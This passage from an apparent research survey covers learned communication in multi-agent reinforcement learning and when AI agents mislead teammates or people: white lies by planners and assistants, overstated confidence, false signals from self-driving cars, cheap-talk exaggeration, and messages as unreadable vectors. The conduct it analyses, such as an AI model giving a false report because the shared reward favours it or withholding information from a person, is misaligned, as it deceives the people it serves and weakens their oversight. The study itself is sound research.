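*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for agents to learn a code. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is treated as another action, and each agent learns its value by Q-learning. This method has the problem described above. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the speaker's network to the listener's during training. The message becomes a number inside one large network, so the training algorithm can calculate how the listener's error would change if the message were slightly higher or lower.

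A simplified version of their example shows why this helps. Let x be +1 if the person is upstairs and −1 if downstairs, and let a be B's choice in the same notation, so the reward is xa. Suppose B's network happens to start out predicting a reward of 0.1ma after receiving message m. The squared error is (xa − 0.1ma)². At m = 0, its slope with respect to m is −0.2x, because a² is always 1. Training moves m against the slope, so it raises A's message when the person is upstairs and lowers it when the person is downstairs, whichever floor B chose. Positive messages then go with "upstairs", so B's coefficient of 0.1 grows too. If the coefficient had started at −0.1, the robots would have settled on the opposite code.

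After training, agents may be able to send only a single bit. DIAL therefore adds noise to the messages during training, which pushes them towards two extremes that are easy to tell apart. Once trained, each agent sends 1 if its message is above zero and 0 otherwise.

In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, exchanged four bits one at a time, and then tried to name the other's digit. RIAL failed to learn the task, while DIAL found a binary code for the ten digits. Both methods did better on an easier problem, a riddle about prisoners who leave each other signals with a light switch, where they found the best strategy for three agents. When there were four agents, those trained with RIAL using separate networks did no better than agents with no communication channel.

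CommNet, from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, extends the idea to large groups. Each agent j has an internal state hⱼ, a list of numbers computed from what it observes. In each round of communication, it receives the average of the other agents' states and updates its own:

cⱼ = (sum of the other agents' h) / (J − 1), and new hⱼ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

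The agents all share one network, and each chooses an action after a couple of rounds of communication. Averaging the messages lets agents join or leave, but a listener cannot easily tell who sent what.

In one game, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity number. Without communication, they covered 59% of the levers, less than the 67% expected from random choice. With CommNet, which let them communicate, they covered 94% when trained on the reward. At a simulated road junction, CommNet reduced the share of runs with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2% for the simplest type of network. On a harder map, the share fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%. Many of the messages at the junction were close to zero, so the cars had learned to stay mostly silent.

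### Codes that outsiders misread

A code that emerges this way is arbitrary, so it may fail with anyone who did not train alongside the speaker. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, scoring +1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes and scores 0. Each pair trained together develops its own code. If Alice and Bob come from different pairs with randomly chosen one-to-one codes, Bob is right a quarter of the time on average when he trusts the signals. He then averages −0.5 per round, which is worse than passing every time. Alice gains nothing from Bob's mistakes, so this is miscommunication rather than deception.

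One remedy is to tie messages to human language. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that add a supervised objective to the usual return, so that messages must match an outside source of meaning. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a review, reports that agents trained to describe their observations in human language worked better with new partners than agents with emergent codes did. A human supervisor can also read such messages directly, though the messages may still be false.

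### ToM2C: predicting a teammate before messaging it

An agent that can work out what its teammates see and intend needs to tell them less. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Yuanfei Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *ToM2C*, built a cooperative agent around it. (This is the other paper that researchers cite as "Wang et al. 2022", alongside Jianrui Wang's survey.)

Their main task has four rotating sensors that must keep five moving targets in view. In one demonstration, sensor D is covering targets 1, 2 and 4 when they drift too far apart for it to follow all three. Sensor A sends D a message, and D gives up targets 1 and 2 to concentrate on target 4. The message passes through the system as follows, with invented probabilities:

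1. A's observation encoder takes in the distance and angle of each target that A can see, with zeros for the hidden ones. It turns them into a set of features for each target.
2. A's theory-of-mind network estimates which targets D can see. It uses D's position and orientation, which all the sensors know, and a memory of earlier steps.
3. The same network then predicts which targets D will choose. Suppose it gives targets 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.9 and 0.1.
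4. A's message sender picks out the targets above 0.5, here only target 4, and combines their features with the estimate of what D sees. From this, a second network decides whether to keep the link from A to D. If it does, A sends D the five probabilities.
5. D's decision maker adds up the messages it has received. It combines them with D's own observation and D's own predictions of what the others will choose. A's message favours target 4, and D expects A to cover targets 1 and 2, so D chooses target 4.
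6. A simple rule turns D towards its target by up to five degrees per step. The sensors communicate again only every ten steps.

The message is therefore A's guess about D's goals, which D can treat as a suggestion. The theory-of-mind network learns from what each teammate actually saw and which targets it actually chose, both of which are available during training. Since D chooses after reading its messages, some predictions may come true because D followed them.

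The theory-of-mind network stays frozen while the team reward trains the other parts, which limits how an agent could learn to mislead. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent when to send or withhold its prediction, but it does not directly teach the agent to distort the prediction for gain. If an agent's reward differed from a teammate's, the most obvious remaining way to mislead that teammate would be for the agent to withhold its predictions selectively.

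A final step removes unnecessary messages. The trainer compares the receiver's choice probabilities without messages, g⁻, to those with them, g, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If messages move D's probability of choosing target 1 from 0.6 to 0.62, the divergence is about 0.0008. If they move it to 0.1, it is about 0.75. The trainer labels all links into a receiver "cut" if the divergence is below a threshold and "keep" otherwise, and the message sender learns to reproduce these labels. The labels are crude because they are based on the combined effect of all of a receiver's incoming messages, and Yuanfei Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they are sometimes wrong.

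### What the parts of ToM2C contribute

The baselines differ mainly in how they communicate. TarMAC broadcasts to every agent, I2C picks its recipients but sends them whole observations, and HiT-MAC relies on a central coordinator. MAPPO and A2C (the basic actor-critic method that ToM2C builds on) send no messages. In the table, message volume is how many numbers are sent in each round.

| Method | Targets covered | Message volume |
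|---|---|---|
| Search using the full state | about 80% | not applicable |
| ToM2C | 75.4% | 30 |
| ToM2C without messages | 71.6% | 0 |
| TarMAC | 70.6% | 384 |
| ToM2C without the theory-of-mind network | 67.7% | not reported |
| MAPPO | 66.9% | 0 |
| I2C | 66.3% | 259 |
| HiT-MAC | 61.5% | 164 |
| A2C | 38.4% | 0 |

Removing the messages lowers performance by less than four percentage points, and the system still does slightly better than TarMAC, which broadcasts constantly. Removing the theory-of-mind network lowers performance by almost eight points, although this also impairs the message sender, which relies on the network's output. Most of the benefit seems to come from predicting teammates rather than talking to them. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) supports this interpretation. Its agents inferred one another's beliefs purely from behaviour, and avoided collisions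 and duplicate work without any messages.

The 37-point gap between A2C and ToM2C overstates the value of theory of mind, since MAPPO closes most of the gap without predictions or messages. The network predicted what teammates saw with 98% accuracy and which targets they chose with 80% accuracy, where guessing would get about 50%. The cutting step reduced message volume from 47 to 30.

In a second task, seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks without colliding. ToM2C scored −0.79, behind HiT-MAC's −0.61 but well ahead of I2C (−1.59), TarMAC (−2.14) and MAPPO (−2.47). However, only ToM2C and HiT-MAC used a ready-made rule for moving to a chosen landmark, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of theory of mind. ToM2C sent more messages here than I2C or HiT-MAC, though much shorter ones.

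### MAIC: messages that change a teammate's preferences

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, go a step further with a method called MAIC. A message in MAIC is a list with one number for each action the receiver could take, and the receiver adds these numbers to its own action values:

Qⱼ(each action) = j's own value for it + the sum of all messages to j about it

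Suppose robot B values going left at 5, going right at 4 and lifting at 1. If A sends −1, +2 and 0, the totals become 4, 6 and 1, and B goes right.

Each agent chooses these numbers using a separate learned model of each teammate. The model takes in the agent's history and the teammate's identity, and an extra training term pushes it to carry information about that teammate's next action. A second term pushes each agent to concentrate its messages on a few teammates. VDN, QMIX or a similar method combines the agents' values, and the team's prediction error trains the message generator through the listener's values, much as in DIAL.

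In a game called Hallway, three agents start at different distances from a goal, see only their own positions and win only if they all arrive together. MAIC solved it, while QMIX, which sends no messages, almost always failed. MAIC also did best on up to 10 of 13 StarCraft maps. On one difficult map it won 96.7% of battles, and still won 96.5% after the researchers deleted 90% of its messages, starting with the smallest. NDQ, a rival method, fell from 72.5% to 7.5% in the same test. Without its teammate models, MAIC did about as well as QMIX, so tailoring messages to teammates seems to matter more than just being able to send them.

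ToM2C's messages are predictions that can be true or false, whereas MAIC's are closer to nudges. A MAIC message that adds two points to the value a teammate assigns to moving right is neither true nor false, so a monitor could judge it only by its effects.

### Recent tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers have more recently studied whether modelling others helps an agent cooperate with partners it has never met. Ni and colleagues start with a varied pool of training partners, group them by how well they play with one another, and train a specialist for each group. When a new partner arrives, theory-of-mind networks predict its intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist whose group fits best. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, this method matched or beat a single all-round agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when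 the cooks could see only part of the kitchen.

*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. During training, a partner model writes out its reasoning while the trainer extracts ten vectors from the partner's internal states. The main agent learns to produce similar vectors from its own point of view before it reasons and acts. It is trained only to match the partner's vectors and gets no reward for doing well at the task.

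This raised the average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 106.7 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Agents with access to the partner's actual plans scored 117.7, so the predictions captured about half of the possible gain. Training the model to describe its partner's reasoning in words raised the score to only 97.6. Scores also rose by 17.3 points on average with GPT-5.4, a much stronger partner that the Qwen model had not trained with. One drawback is that a supervisor can't simply read the vectors, as they could a written description.

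Related work develops the communication channels themselves. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text, and presents them as a counterpart to CommNet that reuses pretrained models. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to set criteria for messages that help agents recover the hidden state. The agents don't have to consult the model at every step.

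### The same skills can inform or mislead

DIAL, ToM2C and MAIC all use a message's effect on what the listener does, which can be just as large when the message is misleading. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for influence itself. An agent earns more the further its signal moves another agent's choices from what they would have been on average, again measured by KL divergence. If B would otherwise pick each floor half the time, and A's signal makes B go upstairs 90% of the time, A earns 0.37 whether the person is upstairs or downstairs.

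In experiments by Jaques and colleagues, influence between agents was cooperative. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements showed the others that there was an apple beyond their view. Jaques and colleagues accept that agents could also influence one another in harmful ways through their actions, but argue that messages are safer because a listener trained on its own reward will ignore any that don't help it. This seems too strong, since a listener can benefit from trusting messages that are right nine times in ten and still be misled by the rest.

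The clearest demonstration that the objective decides comes from Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. Alice knows which goal pays off, and Bob can only watch her. Alice trains alone to maximise

expected reward + β × I

where I is the mutual information between her goal and her actions, or how much her moves reveal about where she is heading. With a positive β she learns to make her goal obvious, and with a negative β she learns to hide it. In two simple games, the first kind of training raised Bob's reward and the second lowered it. The algorithm is identical except for the sign of one number.

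Hiding a goal, like using an unreadable code, need not give Bob a false belief. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) argues that deception also requires a model of what others believe about one's own actions. In its example, a move gives away a player's secret role only if the opponent knows what that player could see. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that intentional deception presupposes theory of mind, because the deceiver must plan for the other to hold a false belief. A simple bluff may need much less, just as Strouse and colleagues' Alice needed no model of Bob to hide her goal. An explicit model of others' beliefs probably matters most when the deceiver has to adapt to a new target.

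ToM2Vec provides direct evidence that the same kind of training can help both teammates and opponents. In the word game Decrypto, a decoder interprets a teammate's clues while an interceptor tries to crack the same code. The training raised the decoder's win rate from 10.4% to 14.8% and the interceptor's from 87.4% to 93.5%. In Overcooked, it also raised agents' accuracy on six-option questions about what their partner believed they were trying to do, from 42% to 52%. A deceiver needs this kind of second-order belief, and questions about it remained the hardest of the three types that Sivakumaran and colleagues asked.

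*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) explains that agents with deeper models of others can manipulate agents with shallower ones, so theory of mind is also a possible defence. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents played poker with or without a memory of their opponents. The more strategic of two classes of deception appeared in 18.2% of hands when agents had both memory and poker instructions, in 11.6% with memory alone, and never without memory. Memory also lets an agent repeat bluffs that worked before, so the experiment does not fully separate modelling an opponent from learning by habit.

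## Does a shared reward remove the reason to mislead a teammate?

In a common-payoff game, an agent that misleads a teammate usually hurts itself. Suppose robot B comes to a damaged footbridge. Crossing earns the team +10 if the bridge holds and −20 if it gives way, and staying put earns 0. Nine in ten of these bridges hold. B can't tell whether this one will, but robot A has inspected it and knows. Without a report from A, B does best to cross, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If A reports what it found and B acts on the report, B crosses only sound bridges, and the average rises to 9. A false report leaves the team 10 worse off if it keeps B off a sound bridge and 20 worse off if it sends B onto a weak one.

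When agents share a reward, the joint policy with the highest return the team can reach is an equilibrium, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. If one agent could raise its own return by changing its policy, it would raise everyone's, so the original policy would not have been the best. Free extra information also cannot lower the best return, because the listener can ignore it. This second point depends on the shared reward, because new information can leave every player worse off when their interests conflict.

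A shared reward can even lead an agent to reveal its own failures. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time, and a person decides whether to run an experiment with it. If the person runs the experiment, both get +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If the assistant leaves error logging off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and both get +0.5 on average.

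All of this concerns the team's best joint policy, which training may not find. It also shows only that misleading a teammate doesn't increase the shared reward when that teammate is already playing its part in that policy.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument that a shared reward removes the reason to mislead a teammate depends on four conditions. The reward must be shared, which it isn't if agents also earn individual bonuses. Opponents must not be listening, since a report that helps a teammate might help them more. Sending messages must carry no penalty, and the listener must respond well to them. The last two conditions can fail even in a team that has no rivals and no conflict of interest.

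*Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) models a speaker who must give up another reward in order to signal. The speaker knows which of n equally likely answers is correct, and the team earns 1 if the listener guesses it. The speaker can either signal or stay silent and do something else that earns the team u. Silence is worth u + 1/n on average, because the listener may still guess correctly, and a perfect code is worth 1. With four answers and u = 0.5, silence is worth 0.75, so signalling is better only if the listener gets more than 75% of signalled answers right. With u = 0.8, silence is worth 1.05, which is more than even a perfect code. In this model, the reward given up by signalling can be a reason to stay silent, but not to say something false.

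If the agents can't communicate, the best joint policy may require one of them to hide information. Emmons and colleagues describe a person who asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with the other software on the machine, and it can only delete entries from the list. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions so that any version the person picks will work. A person who didn't know about the deletions would wrongly conclude that the missing versions were unavailable, but would still choose one that works. Emmons and colleagues prove that a free message channel with enough capacity removes the need for such deletions, because the assistant can tell the person which versions are compatible. They add that real messages take time to read and that people sometimes misunderstand them.

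### A teammate that is too cautious

The argument fails more seriously when the listener responds badly to the truth. In a variant of the footbridge example, A knows only the general risk of 10%, and crossing is still worth 7. But B follows a fixed rule of refusing to cross when the stated risk is above 5%. If A tells the truth, B stays and the team earns 0. If A says there is no risk, B crosses and the team earns 7 on average, so the shared reward favours the false report.

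More generally, crossing at risk r is worth 10(1 − r) − 20r = 10 − 30r, which is positive for any risk below one third, so B's rule is too strict for every risk between 5% and one third.

| True risk | Team's average if A tells the truth | Team's average if A says "no risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 7 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | −2 |

A's report counts as deception under both the survey's definition and that of Ward and colleagues. Unusually, B gains as much from the report as A does. If A and B are trained on the team's return, the algorithm will reinforce the false report as long as B's rule stays in place.

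B's rule may not be a mistake, though. A rational agent would follow the same rule if the penalty for a broken bridge were 190 instead of 20, because 0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190. Suppose B is a person who would be badly hurt, and the designer who wrote −20 left that out. Crossing at a 10% risk then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 = −10, and A's lie does harm. B's refusals look the same whether B is mistaken or the reward function is. A speaker that treats them as irrational assumes that the reward function is right and the listener is wrong, which seems a poor default when the listener is human.

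Emmons and colleagues give a milder example in which nobody says anything false. A person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the person knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average. The person chooses wrongly more often when the settings are close in value. Under a standard model of such mistakes, the person picks the better setting 98% of the time after reading the summary and earns 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, the person picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual, although the gain is tiny.

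Another of their examples involves an outright falsehood. An assistant wants to know whether a person prefers computers built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, because it will later choose one for them. Only ordinary machines are available now, so the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine and watches which one the person picks. The person loses little now, and what the assistant learns helps it choose better later. The incentive to mislead disappears if the person can state the preference and the assistant can reply.

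### When the teammate learns from experience

A teammate that learns won't believe a report of "no risk" for long. A single broken bridge proves the report wrong, and if each crossing carries a 10% risk, there is a 52% chance that at least one bridge has broken after seven crossings. How B then responds depends on what it learns.

B may learn that crossing is worth a 10% risk. An agent trained on the team's return estimates the value of crossing after each message, and after "10%" that estimate settles near 7. B then stops following the 5% rule, and A can tell the truth without lowering the team's return. B must try crossing after hearing "10%" to learn this, but random exploration will eventually lead it to do so. The bridge problem is therefore most likely to last when training cannot change the listener, for example when the listener is a person, a fixed policy or a robot with a hand-written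 safety limit.

Alternatively, B may keep its rule and learn what A's reports are worth. Suppose that a quarter of all bridges carry no risk and the rest carry a 10% risk. The averages per bridge are:

- **A tells the truth:** B crosses only the safe quarter, and the team earns 2.5.
- **A always says "no risk" and B believes it:** B crosses everything, and the team earns 7.75.
- **A always says "no risk" and B has worked this out:** B knows that the average risk is 7.5%, so it never crosses, and the team earns 0.
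- **A says "no risk" for every safe bridge and a third of the risky ones:** the average risk behind the message is exactly 5%, so B crosses even though it knows A's policy, and the team earns 4.25.

Some exaggeration can thus persist even when the listener understands it. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that a listener who knows the other agent's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to the state of the world, even if that policy hides information. They therefore use the term "interference" rather than "deception". But once B understands the exaggeration, A gains only a third as much from it as when B was unaware. If A could persuade B to drop the 5% rule, honest reports would yield the full 7.75, as much as a lie that B never discovers.

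### Planners that could tell white lies

Researchers in automated planning noticed early on that a robot designed to help people could easily end up lying to them. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) starts with a planner that explains its decisions to a human teammate. The planner has its own model of the task and a second model of what the teammate believes. To explain a plan, it searches for changes to the teammate's beliefs that would make the plan look like the best one. Normally it may suggest only changes that are true in its own model. Without that restriction, it can pick a false explanation that is shorter or easier to follow.

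In one example, a rescuer takes a winding route after an earthquake because rubble blocks the direct one. A teammate with the old floor plan asks why. A true explanation has to list every pile of rubble, but falsely saying that a certain door is blocked would be enough on its own. If messages take a long time to send, the lie saves time. It also leaves the teammate with a wrong map, which could delay the team more later if someone needs that door. Lying may also take more computation than telling the truth, because a planner that may say anything has far more possible explanations to search through (*Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, 2024).

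Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people to imagine themselves in this rescue and judge three ways of misleading a teammate. The first was the false explanation. The second was to report an unsearched area as clear to steer the teammate elsewhere. In the third, a rescuer without a key blocked the teammate's path so that the teammate had to take a longer route and unlock the door the rescuer needed. In some groups the deceiver and the target were both human, and in others one of them was a robot.

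Most respondents were either for or against false explanations, with few in the middle. They were most comfortable with misleading a robot, and about 60% approved of giving one the false explanation. Approval fell when the teammate was going to find out, unless the teammate was a robot. The survey measured attitudes and could not show whether such lies help a team, because nobody was actually misled.

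*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* similarly found that people might accept a robot's white lie if it served a more important norm, but strongly disliked robots that concealed things about themselves. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that lies to its user to get them to eat healthily. The assistant has also decided what counts as a benefit, whereas a rescue team could at least agree on that beforehand.

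An earlier version of the rescue study, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), compares such lies with placebos. A placebo depends on the patient's trust in the doctor, and that trust is likely to wear away once patients know that doctors prescribe placebos. B reacts to the false bridge reports in the same way.

### Experiments on people

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes the closest real counterpart to the bridge. People answered questions, such as which period a painting came from, and then saw advice with a stated level of confidence. The advice was more accurate than they were, but they changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers modelled how people responded to advice and used the model to calculate how far to overstate the advice's confidence. Overstating it improved people's final answers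 on nearly all four tasks. In a follow-up with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on photographs of cities.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that an AI's advice helped people less when the AI overstated its confidence. Their AI system identified cities from photographs and was right 70% of the time. When it stated an average confidence of 70%, its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. When it stated 80%, the gain was only 7.2 points, because people accepted more of its wrong answers.

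Overstating confidence helps a listener who makes too little use of good advice and harms one who already relies on it enough, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The advice in the first experiment was right between 78% and 90% of the time, and overstatement helped most on the tasks where the advice was most accurate. A speaker would need to know which kind of listener it had. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method misleads users and isn't suitable for practical use. They gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so participants had little chance to learn that the confidence was inflated.

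Li and colleagues tested whether feedback helps people recognise an overconfident system. Without feedback, only 26% of people recognised that the system was overconfident. The figure rose to 74% when the researchers gave people feedback and told them how the system's stated confidence compared with its real accuracy. People then trusted the system's predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Their overall results did not improve.

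A lie can also make people feel better without making them perform better. Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, asked 34 people, averaging 69 years old, to sort pills while answering memory questions. For half of them, a small robot or a screen sometimes reacted to wrong answers as if they were right. These participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. In the robot sessions, they gave 5.3 correct answers out of ten, against 6.6 for those who got honest feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shim and Arkin count the lower effort as a benefit, but in a rehabilitation exercise it might mean people were trying less hard. If the shared reward had been the number of correct answers, these results would give no reason to lie.

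In a newer driving-simulator trial, *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025), people turn left across the path of a self-driving car that displays an arrow, red for "I want to go first" and green for "I want to yield". The car sometimes shows green when it is planning to go first. The driver then expects it to slow down, so a driver who still doesn't want to go first brakes harder to pass behind it. The car drives through at its normal speed, and the gap between the two vehicles is larger than it would have been without the false signal.

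Among the 12 drivers who were not warned that signals could be false, the average gap was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with truthful signals and 3.40 with signals that were sometimes false. Truthful signals alone produced most of the benefit, and the extra 0.13 seconds is weak evidence that false signals help.

The researchers told 12 other drivers in advance that the display might be false. These drivers rated their trust in it at about 5 out of 10, compared with about 8 in the other group, even after a session in which every signal was true. The two vehicles also took longer to get through the junction than with no display. The possibility of well-meant lies made honest signals less useful to these drivers. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a robot that teased people while handing something over. People enjoyed the teasing robot more and thought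 it more competent, but they also found it less reliable, less ethical and less safe.

### Hanabi and agreed meanings

A message that seems misleading to an outsider may be clear to a team. The card game Hanabi is a good example because its players share one goal, which is to build five piles, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. They may communicate only through a limited number of hints, each of which must be true and must point out all of a player's cards of one colour or one number.

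Experienced players read much more into a hint than its literal content. By a common convention, pointing out a single card as red means "play it now". In five-player games, where each player holds four cards, a team can go further and use one hint to instruct four people at once:

1. Each player's best move gets a number. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards.
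2. Alice sees that the right numbers for Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve are 2, 5, 7 and 0. They add up to 14, and the remainder after dividing by 8 is 6.
3. Hints about numbers given to Bob, Carol, Dan or Eve stand for 0 to 3, and hints about colours given to the same four stand for 4 to 7. To send a 6, Alice tells Dan which of his cards are blue.
4. Bob can see the other three hands, whose numbers add up to 12. He needs the number that turns 12 into a remainder of 6, which is 2, so he plays his third card. Carol, Dan and Eve work out their own moves in the same way.

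Alice used a remark about Dan's blue cards to tell Bob to play his third card, and the colour blue was irrelevant. A newcomer in Dan's seat might think she wanted him to play a blue card, but that would be a miscommunication, like one between agents that have learned different codes. Players who know the code form no false belief, so Alice deceives none of them.

A move called a finesse comes closer to deception. Suppose the red pile is empty, and Alice points out a single red card in Carol's hand. By the simple convention this should be a red 1, but it is a red 2. Bob, who plays before Carol, sees the 2 and realises that Alice's hint makes sense only if he holds the red 1. He plays his newest card, which the finesse convention tells him is the red 1, and Carol's card becomes playable. If Carol knew only the simple convention, she would wrongly believe for one turn that her card was a red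 1. If she knows about finesses, she keeps both possibilities in mind until Bob has moved.

The two robots at the footbridge could also agree on a convention that "clear" means "the risk is low enough to make crossing worthwhile", which in their case is any risk under one third. A could then truthfully say "clear" at a 10% risk, and B could cross without believing that the bridge was safe. This works only if B is willing to replace its 5% rule with A's judgement. If B would refuse to cross once it understood the convention, A's report gets B to cross only when B misunderstands it, and A is still deceiving B.

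## What happens when teammates' rewards differ?

Even a small difference between teammates' rewards can make exact reports useless. Suppose robot A has surveyed a flooded village and knows what share x of a truckload of supplies the village needs. All values of x from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Robot B chooses the share y to send. B loses (y − x)², so it does best by sending exactly what the village needs. A loses (y − x − b)², where b is A's bias, so A does best if B sends a little more, perhaps because A's designer added a bonus for every crate that arrives.

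If b is 0.1 and B takes A's figures at face value, A does best to add 0.1 to each. B then learns to subtract 0.1, A learns to add more, and B can no longer infer x exactly from the figures. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium A reports only which of several ranges x lies in. B then sends the amount that best suits that range, which here is its midpoint.

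When x is on the boundary between two ranges, A must have no preference between the two messages. Its ideal amount, x + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints, which happens only if each range is 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the amounts by which the others exceed the first add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must be below 1 to leave any room for the first range. The most messages A can use is therefore the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

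| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries between ranges | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, A can only say "low" or "high", and B sends 0.15 or 0.65. If the village needs exactly 0.3, A would like B to send 0.4, which is halfway between the two. With a bias of 0.25 or more, A says the same thing whatever it has seen, which economists call babbling. Babbling is an equilibrium at smaller biases too, because A has no reason to be informative if B ignores it. But Crawford and Sobel show that, before A learns x, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, corrected the proof that these equilibria exist. The theorem itself was right.)

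A also loses out because B can't fully trust its reports. At a bias of 0.1, A's average loss is 0.041. If A could commit to reporting x exactly, B would always send x and A would lose only 0.1² = 0.01. But cheap talk isn't binding, and once A knows x, it would rather exaggerate.

B is poorly informed, but A hasn't deceived it. "High" is true whenever A says it, and B knows how wide a range the word covers. Under Ward and colleagues' test of belief, this might still be deception because B acts as though x were exactly 0.65, but by that standard, reporting any rounded figure would also be deception.

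### Learners in the same game

Crawford and Sobel's listener knows the speaker's bias and how it uses its messages. Trained agents have to find this out by trial and error. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had a sender and a receiver learn a version of the game with six possible values of x. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. The agents nearly always ended up at an equilibrium or very close to one, and the sender conveyed less as its bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. (With only six values, babbling becomes the only equilibrium above 0.3 instead of at 0.25.)

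In one variant, where low values of x were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan think the sender may be manipulating the receiver. They have no convincing explanation, but they suspect it happens because several actions are equally good for the receiver. This is one odd result among many settings, so it is weak evidence that simple learners can permanently fool each other.

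In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the sender learn. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it. They prove that when the sender is biased, learning never settles. In their simulations, the sender used the same message for every x above some threshold. Below the threshold, its messages were almost exact, but their meanings kept shifting because at each value of x the sender could gain by using the message for the next value up. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

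Constant exaggeration therefore need not fool a listener that keeps adjusting for it. A listener that adjusts too slowly would interpret each inflated message by its old meaning and hold a false belief that benefits the speaker until it caught up.

Exaggeration can also appear when the rewards are identical, because learners experiment. Suppose one in ten of A's messages is random and A otherwise reports x exactly. When B hears "0.9", it allows for the chance that the message is random and sends only 0.86. A can correct for this by saying "0.95", which makes B send 0.905. Calvano and colleagues found that such corrections blurred the messages near both ends of the scale, but in simulations with 21 possible values, the agents still got at least 98% of the benefit of perfect communication.

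### From no conflict to total conflict

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, studied a game in which a sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle, and the receiver chooses a point after hearing the sender's message. In each version of the game, the targets are a fixed angle apart, from 0°, where the agents want the same thing, to 180°, where they want opposite things. Agents trained by standard methods communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all from 120° upwards.

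Geometry suggests that a sender does worse by revealing everything than by staying silent when its target is more than 90° from the receiver's. A receiver that guesses blindly lands 90° from each target on average, while a fully informed one goes to its own target and misses the sender's by the angle between them. Beyond 90°, only partial disclosure can still benefit the sender.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a common test called positive listening, which checks whether messages change what the listener does. A message that harms the listener can pass this test. When rewards conflict, Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore check whether both agents do better with messages than without them. If the sender gains and the listener loses,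 they call it manipulation.

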